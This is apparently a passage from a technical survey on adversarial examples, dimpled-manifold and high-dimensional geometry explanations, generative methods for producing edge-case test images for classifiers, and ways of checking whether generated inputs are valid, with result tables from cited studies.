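Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built an example in which errors lie on the data manifold and close to the data. Their classifier had to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, a point was on. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points, tested it on 20 million more, and found no errors. They then ran a search that stayed on the manifold by returning to the sphere after every step. It found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random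 points on the inner sphere. The closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier with a small error rate on the sphere must have errors this close. The average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where μ is the error rate on the inner sphere and n is the number of dimensions. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 in 10 million limits the average distance to about 0.23. Doubling that distance would require an error rate far below 1 in 10²⁰, so small improvements in accuracy hardly move the errors away. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator. Even if all the errors are packed around one pole, they must extend almost to the equator to cover 1% of the surface, and most points are then near them.

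A simpler network whose design suited the problem avoided such errors by learning a perfect boundary from unlimited data. When trained on a million points, the same network still made no errors on 20 million test points, but more than half of its 500 coefficients were wrong. Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰, so no practical test on random points would have revealed the faulty coefficients.

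The spheres are a counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples must lie off the manifold. They are weaker evidence about images, because a sphere in 500 dimensions is 499-dimensional, so only one direction leads off it. If the manifold of MNIST digits has 13 dimensions, 771 directions lead off it. The limit on distance doesn't carry over to MNIST either. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but is 6.59 away on average, whereas a real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. The digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so rare errors don't have to be close. An MNIST classifier can therefore become more robust without becoming more accurate, which a classifier of the spheres can't do once it reaches the limit.

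### The dimpled manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) offers an explanation for perturbations that do leave the manifold. In its analogy, images of cats and bowls of guacamole are points scattered over a horizontal sheet in a three-dimensional room. Shamir and colleagues argue that during training the decision boundary quickly moves towards the sheet until it lies almost flat against it, then slowly forms shallow dimples that pass just below each cat and just above each guacamole. The training loss depends only on points on the sheet, so the network is free to use the vertical direction, and small dimples take less bending than vertical walls between the two groups.

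This would explain why perturbations are tiny, since the boundary is just above or below each image. It would also explain why they leave the manifold and look like noise, because the shortest way to the boundary is perpendicular to the sheet, and that direction need not have anything to do with the target class. Adversarial training pushes the dimples deeper. Once they are deep enough, the gradient also points partly along the sheet, which fits the observation that perturbations against robust networks often somewhat resemble the target class.

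The model may also explain a strange result from researchers at MIT. They perturbed every training image until a network misclassified it, then trained a second network on the perturbed images with the first network's wrong labels. The second network never saw a recognisable cat labelled as a cat, yet it labelled many real cats correctly. The MIT researchers suggested that the perturbations contain faint patterns that help to predict the class. In the dimpled model, the second network learns a boundary that happens to put the original images on the correct side. Shamir and colleagues accept that both explanations could be true.

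In small artificial cases, such as a line in a plane, Shamir and colleagues could watch the decision boundary approach the manifold and then form dimples. For natural images, they had to approximate the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Their dimpled manifold model agrees well with what Stutz and colleagues measured. It explains less about the concentric spheres, where the search found errors on the manifold itself.

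### Evidence from 2026

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, showed that errors fill large connected regions close to real images, whereas early work had described adversarial examples as rare pockets in the input space. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they found the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly across these directions. It was usually not much greater in random directions between them, although it could be measured only where the boundary lay within the valid range of pixel values. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and made it flatter, and it affected both properties more than the choice of network or its accuracy did.

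These measurements also suggest that the perturbations point mostly off the manifold, although Paiton and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the images in one CIFAR-10 class have about 20 dimensions. If the estimate is right, fifty perpendicular directions can have at most 20/50 of their squared length along the manifold on average, so at least 60% must point off it.

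*GeoDetect* (2026) reports a similar pattern inside vision-language models, which turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes its content. The embeddings of perturbed images had larger components in directions where those of clean images rarely have large ones, and a detector can look for this difference. When a system has a detector, Malinin and Gales count an attack as successful only if it changes the label and escapes detection, which is a fairer measure than the label alone.

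The low probability of off-manifold inputs is a reasonable argument for discounting errors that occur by chance, but a less convincing one for discounting deliberate attacks. Attackers choose their inputs, and Stutz and colleagues found that an unrestricted search nearly always leaves the manifold. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) splits the expected loss under attack into an on-manifold and an off-manifold part, and uses this argument to conclude that the off-manifold part is small.

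Salvatore and colleagues trace the whole problem to the size of the region in which a network is confident about a class. They started from random noise, altered it until the network gave one class a probability above 90%, and measured how many dimensions the resulting images spread over. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images spread over about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real images by the same measure. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had smaller spreads, and their confident regions were further from noise images. Even the most robust networks had a spread of about 250 dimensions. Some of the images from these networks looked like their class, such as a recognisable dog or horse, but only in the lowest-dimensional classes.

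The dimension figures describe how evenly the samples spread. Any region above 90% strictly has all 3,072 dimensions, because probabilities change continuously with the pixels. Each search starts from its own noise image and stops as soon as it passes 90%, so if the confident region is only a short step away, the samples probably keep most of the spread of the starting noise. In that case, spread and distance partly measure the same thing, and the correlation between them is weaker evidence for a cause than it appears. Even without the correlation, the short distances show how little a search has to change the noise before a standard network becomes confident in almost any class.

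## How do generative models make inputs at the edge of the data?

A search that changes pixels directly nearly always produces images off the manifold. To make unusual images that still look like photographs or handwriting, testers use a generative model, a network that has learned from examples what such images look like.

### From a latent code to an image

A generative model starts from a latent code, a list of numbers much shorter than the list of pixels, and its decoder turns the code into an image. One common kind, the variational autoencoder, also has an encoder that turns images into codes. Training adjusts the two networks so that an image changes little when it passes through both, and so that the codes of the training images roughly follow a bell curve around zero. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2020) shows such a model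 for MNIST with two numbers per code. Digits that look alike get neighbouring codes, so the 4s and 9s overlap, and a code from the overlap may decode to an image between the two.

Codes near the centre usually decode to ordinary images, and codes far out are more likely to decode to strange ones. In the two-number model, the bell curve is about 3,000 times lower at (3, 3) than at (1, 1), so the decoder was trained on very few codes like (3, 3).

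A strange image from the decoder may be an outlier, which the classifier should reject, or an unusual member of a known class, which the classifier should still assign to that class. The decoder doesn't indicate which it has produced.

### Outliers for the classifier to reject

Vernekar and colleagues used a variational autoencoder to surround the digits with outliers, which then filled their classifier's extra class. Some of these outliers lie just off the learned manifold. The method takes a real digit x and calculates how each of its 784 pixels would respond to a small change in each of the eight numbers in its code. These responses give eight directions along the manifold, which leaves 776 dimensions perpendicular to it. The method picks a random perpendicular direction v of length 1 and takes a step:

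$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta v$$

The step length β is a random number between 0.1 and 1. Even the longest step changes a typical pixel by only about 0.036, so the digit stays legible, even though the classifier learns to reject it.

Other outliers stay on the learned manifold but lie at its edge. To make these, the method fits a bell curve to the codes of each class, finds the ellipsoid that contains 95% of them, and decodes random points on the ellipsoid's surface. This mostly changes the strokes rather than the background. However, 5% of training digits have codes outside the ellipsoid, so some of these outliers are probably untidy digits.

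The classifier trained on both kinds accepted 1.6% of handwritten letters at the threshold that accepts 95% of digits. An earlier method, which took its outliers from a generative adversarial network (GAN), accepted 31.0%. In a GAN, a generator learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Accuracy on digits barely changed, from 99.0% to 98.9%.

The 1.6% is almost suspiciously low. If the 26 letters are equally common, about 3.8% of them are Os. A detector that accepts 95% of digits must accept at least about half of the zeros, so if it couldn't distinguish an O from a zero, the Os alone would bring the rate to at least about 1.9%. The classifier may separate them because people write Os rounder than zeros, or because the two collections were processed differently.

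Photographs are harder to generate. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced Dream-OOD, which uses Stable Diffusion, a model that turns captions into pictures. The model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by an embedding of the caption. Nobody can write captions for every possible unknown object, so Dream-OOD searches for unusual embeddings instead.

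It first trains a network to give each training image an embedding h close to the text embedding of its class. With all the image embeddings scaled to length 1, the training minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{\,t_y \cdot h/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,t_j \cdot h/\tau}}$$

where t_y is the text embedding of the correct class and τ is a temperature of 0.1. This is the ordinary softmax loss, with the class names' embeddings as fixed weights. Pictures of jellyfish therefore cluster around the embedding for "jellyfish", in a space that the diffusion model can decode.

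The method then samples from the edges of the clusters:

1. For each training image, measure the distance from its embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour. A large distance suggests that the image is at the edge.
2. Draw several points from a narrow bell curve around an edge embedding.
3. Keep the point whose own k-th nearest neighbour is furthest away.
4. Give this point to Stable Diffusion in place of the embedding for the class name.

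For example, if five embeddings lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 7 and k is 2, the distance to the second-nearest neighbor is 1 for the embedding at 2 and 5 for the one at 7, so the method would sample around 7. As the bell curve widens, the pictures gradually stop looking like jellyfish, and if it is too wide, they are so remote that they no longer help the detector.

Du and colleagues compared this with simpler ways of choosing embeddings. They trained a CIFAR-100 classifier on each set of pictures and tested it on five collections of real OOD photographs. The table gives the averages.

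| Embeddings given to the diffusion model | FPR at 95% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-OOD | 40.3% | 90.2% |
| Midpoints between two classes | 43.4% | 87.1% |
| Class names plus Gaussian noise | 45.3% | 88.8% |
| Class names plus noise trained to move away from the data | 48.1% | 87.7% |
| Names of other classes | 49.9% | 85.9% |

Adding plain Gaussian noise to a class embedding tended to give either normal pictures of the class or pictures far from it, with little in between. Midpoints mostly gave pictures of known classes, and the trained noise gave pictures unrelated to the data.

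Dream-OOD also draws its candidates from Gaussian noise, but it does better than plain noise because it starts at the edge of the data and keeps only the most remote of several draws. It lowers FPR by five points and raises AUROC by just over one. These gains are useful but much smaller than the gaps between noise and search in pixel space. Even random embeddings decode to fairly realistic pictures, so a search has less to improve.

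### Using the outliers as tests

Both methods mainly supply training data, where a few bad examples do little harm. Even if some of the generated "non-jellyfish" are jellyfish, the detector can still improve on average, and researchers can check whether it did by testing it on real OOD photographs.

In a test, every such picture counts against the detector. Suppose 20% of the generated outliers show a known class. A perfect detector that accepts 95% of ordinary images would then accept 19% of the "outliers", and would fail a test that allows at most 10%. The tester has to check the pictures individually, or at least estimate how many show a known class.

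A detector may also do well on generated tests because it trained on pictures from the same generator and learned to recognise that generator's style, as the retrained networks of Nguyen and colleagues learned the style of pattern-encoded images. The test pictures should therefore come from a different generator, or at least a different sampling method.

### Are real outliers better?

Before diffusion models, real photographs made better training outliers than GAN-generated images. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained classifiers to give every class the same probability on a large, varied collection of unrelated pictures. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 88.1% for a normally trained classifier, 89.6% for one trained alongside a GAN that supplied outliers, and 97.2% for the second classifier after further training on the real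 pictures. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 67.2%, 69.3% and 77.9%.

Noise was an even worse source of outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues used training images with added noise as outliers, the network soon memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. The variety of outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier detected OOD images much better with outliers from 30 classes than from 10, but going beyond 30 classes barely helped. Using only 50,000 images from a collection of 80 million hardly weakened the results.

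Dream-OOD partly reverses this finding. On CIFAR-100, Du and colleagues compared 100,000 generated pictures with 300,000 real ones. The generated pictures gave a lower FPR at 95% (40.31% against 54.32%), but the real ones gave a slightly higher AUROC (91.34% against 90.15%). The generated pictures are therefore the better choice at the 95% threshold, although the real ones separate the two groups slightly better over all thresholds.

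The two studies are consistent because their generators learned from very different data. The 2018 GAN learned only from the classifier's own small training set, whereas Stable Diffusion learned from 5 billion captioned pictures, so the variety in its synthetic outliers comes from real photographs.

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze et al., 2026) applies the same idea to object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a scene and label it. Detectors learn to treat anything without a label as background, so they may not detect a sofa on the road. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street, used Stable Diffusion to paint them into real street scenes, and trained the detector to label them as a new class.

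On a benchmark of real road obstacles, the trained detector found 474 of 557 objects. The same type of detector without this training found 142, even when any box counted as a find. The trained detector also made more false detections, 471 against 144. On a set of unusual scenes from the web, the trained detector found slightly fewer objects than the untrained one, 419 against 445, but made fewer false detections, 1,222 against 6,772.

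The generated objects did not have to match those in the benchmarks. Twenty of the 90 object types also appeared in the benchmarks, and removing them reduced performance about as much as removing 20 types that did not. Using a quarter of the painted objects gave most of the improvement.

Correct labels mattered more. Stable Diffusion sometimes painted another car when it was supposed to replace one with something unusual. A second model checked every painted region and found 1,307 of these cars. Restoring the original pictures raised the detector's average precision on cars (a score that combines finding objects with avoiding false detections) from 51.0% to 54.7%. Without the check, a test made from these scenes would have counted some correct car detections as errors.

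### Valid inputs near the decision boundary

If the classifier should keep the label, the correct label for the generated image must be known. Byun and colleagues use a conditional autoencoder, whose decoder receives a label along with the code. Given the label 5, the decoder should produce an image of a 5, so any other answer from the classifier counts as an error.

The simplest way to use such a model is to draw codes at random. Like a noise test, this chooses inputs without using the classifier, but most draws give a plausible digit. Byun and colleagues also search for codes that make the classifier uncertain. They measure uncertainty by running the classifier several times with some of its units switched off at random. Searching for uncertainty alone would lead to codes far from the centre and unrealistic images, so their objective also rewards codes close to the centre.

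Other methods directly target a decision boundary. Mimicry, a tool introduced in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024), finds the classifier's second-ranked class for an image and moves the image towards that class. It uses a StyleGAN, a GAN whose latent code acts separately on each layer of the generator. Early layers control the overall shape and later layers control the fine detail, so Mimicry can change one without the other.

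*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) describes a search that mixes the codes of two classes in chosen layers, with a weight λ that runs from 0 for the original class to 1 for the rival. If the classifier changes its answer at λ = 0.5, the search tries 0.25. If the classifier still gives the original class there, the search tries 0.375, and so on. Ten halvings locate the change to within 0.001, provided the answer changes only once between λ = 0 and λ = 1.

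Every classifier has boundaries. For example, a digit classifier's answer has to change somewhere between a 3 and an 8. Finding a boundary reveals a fault only if the answer changes while people still see a 3, so a person has to look at the image just beyond the boundary.

Merabishvili and colleagues tested whether more typical images make better tests. A technique called truncation moves a code w towards the average code w̄:

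$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and at ψ = 0.5 the code moves halfway to the average. Lower values give more realistic but less varied images. An adaptive version lowers ψ separately for each code until the image is acceptable. Another experiment used truncation without mixing, lowering ψ until the classifier changed its answer. The table shows the share of starting codes that led to an image that two assessors accepted as valid but the classifier got wrong.

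| Method | MNIST | Fashion MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, no truncation | 2.2% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 4.4% | 6.1% | 10.7% |
| Mixing, adaptive ψ | 9.3% | 13.0% | 5.1% |
| Truncation alone | 3.8% | 26.8% | 6.0% |

Some truncation helped on all three datasets, but the best method differed for each. Each figure is based on only 11 to 25 accepted images, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. A tester with a new dataset would benefit from trying several settings on a small sample first.

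*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) presents LATTE, which does not use the search. LATTE encodes a real image and an "anchor" image from another class, then moves the real image's code part of the way towards the anchor's. It divides the line between the codes into ten steps and stops at or before the fifth, because after that the result starts to resemble the anchor. The model then replaces the new code with the nearest entries from a fixed list it learned in training, which keeps the decoded image plausible. Each anchor gives a different direction, so one image can produce thousands of tests.

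They compared LATTE with Mimicry and SINVAD, an older method that moves through a latent space step by step. Each method generated 10,000 images. In the table, drift is the distance between an image and its original in the features of a separate vision model, where 0 means the features are identical.

| Method | Changed answers, MNIST | Time | Changed answers, ImageNet | Time | Drift, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
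| SINVAD | 322 | 11.8 s | 815 | 72.3 s | 0.093 |
| Mimicry | 2,451 | 38.3 s | 5,429 | 198.4 s | 0.114 |
| LATTE | 2,982 | 8.7 s | 6,284 | 51.3 s | 0.066 |

The classifiers were LeNet-4 (a small early network) on MNIST and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. LATTE changed the most answers in the least time, and its images stayed closest to the originals. The times exclude training the generative models.

Duan and colleagues count any changed answer as a failure, though they acknowledge that a change is not necessarily an error. An image halfway between a 4 and a 9 may really have become a 9. The autoencoder could also change some answers merely by blurring the picture. Encoding and decoding the original images without changing the encodings would show how often this happens.

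Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence. They ran the generated images through two classifiers and counted disagreements. When the classifiers disagree about an image that has one correct label, at least one of them must be wrong. LATTE produced 2,756 disagreements in 10,000 images on MNIST, compared with 264 for SINVAD. This criterion still leaves open how to treat ambiguous images, and it misses every error that the two classifiers share.

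### Editing the caption

Latent searches give little control over what changes in a picture. Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, edit a caption and generate a new picture from it. They aim for pictures that differ from the test set more than adversarial perturbations do, but less than a change to sketches or cartoons would. The method repeats these steps for up to three rounds:

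1. Start from a simple caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly".
2. Ask a language model, GPT-6 Luna, for ten edits that add another object, alter the dragonfly's appearance or change the setting.
3. Discard implausible captions.
4. Generate a picture from each remaining caption.
5. Discard the pictures in which an object detector can't find a dragonfly.
6. Run the rest through a fairly weak classifier and keep the one with the highest loss. Its caption is the starting point for the next round.

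The plausibility filter uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The limit is 80, which corresponds to an average uncertainty about each next word equal to that of a choice among 80 equally likely words. The filter is fairly permissive, and in one example the dragonfly is perched on a porcelain teacup and surrounded by tiny orbiting planets, against a blurred pond.

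The pictures reduced the accuracy of image classifiers by about 45% and of models that answer questions about pictures by about 23%. In one comparison, four ImageNet classifiers averaged 77.0% accuracy after one round of edits, 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three. Three rounds took 1.68 minutes of GPU time per image, while a single round of LANCE, an earlier caption-editing method, took 19.35 minutes. Three rounds on 1,000 images would therefore take 28 hours on one GPU, far longer than LATTE needs, but the tester gets a written description of what changed.

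Sivakumar and colleagues also generated pictures from the unedited captions. Accuracy on these was either within about one percentage point of accuracy on real photographs or higher, so the drop is due to the edits rather than to the pictures being synthetic. Networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations did no better than ordinary ones.

The method keeps only the hardest picture of each batch, so the accuracy figures do not estimate how often the classifiers would fail on unusual photographs. If a classifier misclassified each picture independently with a probability of 20%, it would misclassify the hardest of ten 89% of the time. The effect is weaker when one classifier is used to select the pictures and another is tested on them, but it remains because classifiers share many weaknesses.

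One of these shared weaknesses involves hot-air balloons. For 569 pictures, the version with an added balloon was the hardest for each of six different classifiers. Three models that played no part in the selection were 11.9 percentage points less accurate on the balloon versions than on other versions of the same pictures. Adding a salt flat made the pictures easier to classify.

However, some of the "balloon" answers counted as errors may be correct. "Balloon" is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a classifier that answers "balloon" for a picture of a dragonfly under a balloon has correctly named something in the picture. Accepting the label of any clearly visible object would separate these answers from real mistakes.

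### What noise cannot find, and what generators miss

A noise test could not have found the balloon effect, because random pixels have no correct label. Errors such as reading a 4 as a 9, or missing a dragonfly against an odd background, appear only in pictures with recognisable content. These errors also come with a description, so an engineer can collect real photographs of the same situation and check whether the classifier fails on those too.

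Generative tests, by contrast, tend to miss simple inputs such as static and blank frames. A model trained on photographs learns not to produce them, so it is unlikely to generate the black images that ViM accepted on the ConvNeXt. Training on difficult, realistic outliers doesn't necessarily help detect such images either. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave the hardest outliers more weight in training, detection improved on the hardest OOD inputs but became slightly worse on noise.

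## How can a tester check what a generated input is?

When a classifier labels a generated 5 as a 6, either the classifier has made a mistake or the generator has turned the 5 into a 6. Until the tester knows which, the result is not evidence against the classifier. Conventional programs often reject unsuitable inputs. A square-root function, for example, can report an error when given a negative number. A classifier does not, as Riccio and Tonella point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022), so the tester has to check the inputs.

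They call an input valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the classifier's labels. A valid input need not be realistic, since an absurdly edited picture of a dog may still be recognisable as a dog. If the test expects a particular label, the tester must also check that people would give the input that label. To test whether the classifier rejects inputs it should not label, the tester instead needs an image that shows none of its classes.

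Noise needs almost no checking, which is a large part of why noise tests are cheap. Checking generated images takes people's time.

### Human judgement

Riccio and Tonella compared five generators on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. DeepXplore changes an image's brightness or adds patches to it, DLFuzz adds faint noise, and DeepJanus turns a digit into a line drawing and moves its control points. SINVAD and Feature Perturbations use generative models. Each generator made 100 images from images of the digit 5 for each digit dataset and 20 from images of pizza for ImageNet, except where DeepJanus was unsuitable because it could not adequately represent photographs. Every generated image changed the classifier's answer, so a tester who didn't check the images would have counted them all as failures.

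The checkers were 220 people from a crowdsourcing website. Two of them looked at each image, and each person either chose a class or marked it as outside the task. Riccio and Tonella excluded the images on which the two disagreed. The table shows the share of the remaining images that people judged valid, and the share of the valid ones that kept their original label.

| Generator | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
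|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

Most of the images were valid, but on average only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label. SINVAD's house numbers looked convincing, and the two checkers agreed on 74 of its 100 images and accepted 67 of those. But people rarely read the images as 5s, so only about six of the 100 apparent failures were confirmed errors.

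These figures probably overstate the generators' performance, because the images that Riccio and Tonella set aside are likely to be the most ambiguous ones. They set aside between a quarter and a third of the house-number images. The ImageNet results are less certain than the digit results, because they rest on 20 images per generator and the two checkers agreed on only ten of SINVAD's. Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, so the checkers chose among the original class, the classifier's answer, some other object and no real object.

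### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder trained only on digits should reconstruct digits well and other images badly. A tester can measure the difference between an image and its reconstruction, called the reconstruction error, and reject the image if the error is too large. Riccio and Tonella tried two validators that work this way but set the threshold differently. SelfOracle fits a probability distribution to the errors on the training images and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of the distribution, here 0.01%, lies above it. DAIV also needs images from outside the task, such as clothing for a digit classifier, and picks the threshold that best separates them from the task's own images.

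Both validators react to low-level details that people ignore. All MNIST digits have a black background, so faint noise there makes an image hard to reconstruct. DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that both checkers could read. SelfOracle accepted all 99, but it rejected 60 of the 75 legible DeepXplore digits and accepted all 18 DeepXplore digits that people had rejected. DeepXplore turns some images almost completely black or white, and a nearly black image may be easy for an autoencoder to reconstruct because most of every digit image is black.

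The check becomes too lenient when the dataset is varied. An autoencoder trained on ImageNet learns so many edges and textures that it can reconstruct almost anything. Both validators accepted every generated ImageNet image, including four from SINVAD that people saw as jumbles of unrelated parts.

On average the validators agreed with people 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella describe as a good match. But people accepted most of the images, so a validator that accepted everything would have agreed with them more often:

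| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 67% | 70% | 87% |
| SelfOracle | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| Accepting every image | 96% | 81% | 87% |

Reconstruction error also can't show whether a valid image has kept its label. SINVAD's house numbers passed both validators without exception.

### Likelihood under a density model

Another check is to reject images to which a density model (a generative model that can estimate likelihoods) gives a low probability density p(x). Normalising flows are convenient for this because they give the density exactly. A flow is an invertible network f that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers z = f(x). Training makes the lists for ordinary images resemble independent draws from a standard bell curve. The density is then

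$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

where p_z is the density of the bell curve and the last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this check can fail completely. They trained a flow called Glow on one dataset and measured the density it assigned to images from another. The table gives the results in bits per pixel value, where a lower number means a higher density.

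| Trained on | Test images from the same dataset | Images from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |

The model trained on animals and vehicles gave house numbers a higher density than it gave new pictures of animals and vehicles. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value makes the density of a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high. Two other types of density model also gave house numbers the higher density. A model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density than house numbers.

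One explanation is that high density doesn't imply high probability. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues imagine a bell curve over images that is centred on plain grey, so the plain grey image has the highest density. The length of Gaussian noise grows with the square root of the number of values, so with 3,072 values, nearly every random draw lies about 55 standard deviations from the centre. The region where these draws fall is called the typical set. Draws almost never land near plain grey, because the region around the centre has so little volume. A real model trained on clothing images showed the same pattern. A completely black image had the highest density of all the inputs tested, but the model never generated one.

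Their remedy is to reject unusually high densities as well as low ones. For a batch of M images, the test computes

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) \;-\; H\right|$$

where H is the average of −log p over the training images. It rejects the batch if the result is larger than for 99% of batches of ordinary images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of batches of two house numbers and all batches of ten. A tester could use it to find out whether a generator's output as a whole resembles the training data, but it is less suitable for picking out individual bad images. It also fails when two datasets have the same spread of densities. A Glow model trained on faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same densities as faces, so even batches of 200 didn't help.

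Later work tried to explain why simple images get high densities. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which has little to do with what a picture shows. Changing the network's design made it learn more about content and improved detection. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) adds that the region around such an image must have a tiny volume, because the model never generates anything there. This fits the finding that the effect arises only when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images.

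A tester can examine the numbers z instead of the density. For an ordinary image, the length of z should be close to √d, where d is the number of values. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty* that length alone isn't enough, since the list (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0) has the right length in five dimensions. This example is mild, because a value of √5, or about 2.2, isn't very rare. But in 3,072 dimensions, the same construction has one value 55 standard deviations from the mean and zeros everywhere else, and it still passes the length check. *The Signal in the Noise* instead tests whether z as a whole looks like draws from a bell curve, which works for single images.

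Osada and colleagues use reconstruction error instead. In theory, running a flow forwards and then backwards returns the original image exactly. In practice, rounding errors build up, and they expect these errors to be larger off the manifold. Their score reached an average AUROC above 95% on ImageNet. It also detects adversarial perturbations, which is useful in a detector, but a tester who used it to check validity would discard perturbed 5s that people can still read.

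Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect density model wouldn't solve the problem, because densities depend on how the data are expressed. Suppose a brightness x is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so that 0.01 and 0.64 have the same density. If a file stores x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2x), which is 50 for the first value and 0.78 for the second. The brightnesses haven't changed, but a density threshold could now accept one and reject the other. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) argues that the failures of likelihood don't prove that the models had learned the wrong densities, because its own test worked well in the same settings.

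### Distance in feature space

A tester can also measure how far an image's features lie from those of real images, as the Mahalanobis method does. But if the features come from the classifier under test, the check shares the classifier's weaknesses. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so it gave both much the same features, and the Mahalanobis method reached an AUROC of only 53.7%.

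Feature distance can also reject valid images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes an oddly written 5 that a classifier took for a 0. The detector flagged it as OOD because few training images had similar features. A tester who relied on the flag would have discarded a real classifier error. The closest class in feature space was the 5s, so a person who saw those neighbours could recover the right label.

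Features from a separate network avoid some of this overlap. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj yahmed and colleagues (2025) used LPIPS, which compares a generated image with its original using features from AlexNet. They tested SINVAD and three other generators on 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset. In the table, "failures" is the share of originals for which the generator found at least one misclassified version, and a lower distance means a closer match to the original.

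| Generator | MNIST: failures | MNIST: distance | CIFAR-10: failures | CIFAR-10: distance | ImageNet: failures | ImageNet: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71.4% | 0.45 | 72.0% | 0.23 | 34.0% | 0.22 |
| DeepFault | 1.0% | 0.17 | 90.0% | 0.61 | 42.6% | 0.44 |
| AdvGAN | 99.1% | 0.12 | 83.8% | 0.29 | 32.0% | 0.30 |
| SINVAD | 89.0% | 0.29 | 52.3% | 0.56 | 100.0% | 0.94 |

SINVAD's autoencoder couldn't handle ImageNet's large photographs and produced invalid images, including black ones. A black image no longer shows the original object, so almost any answer the classifier gives counts as a failure. This makes SINVAD look like by far the best generator for ImageNet when judged by failures alone, but the problem is visible in the distance of 0.94. SINVAD did better in Riccio and Tonella's study, where it used a stronger generative model.

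Mzoughi and colleagues report that generators with more failures tended to produce less natural images, although on MNIST AdvGAN had both the most failures and the most natural images. They didn't ask people to judge the images. A small distance between the original and generated images is weak evidence that the original label is still correct, because one short stroke can turn a 4 into a 9.

### Known objects in sets of unknown ones

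Real photographs need checking too. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the main collections used as OOD tests for ImageNet classifiers, and counted those that showed an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Collection | Images with an ImageNet object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
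| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

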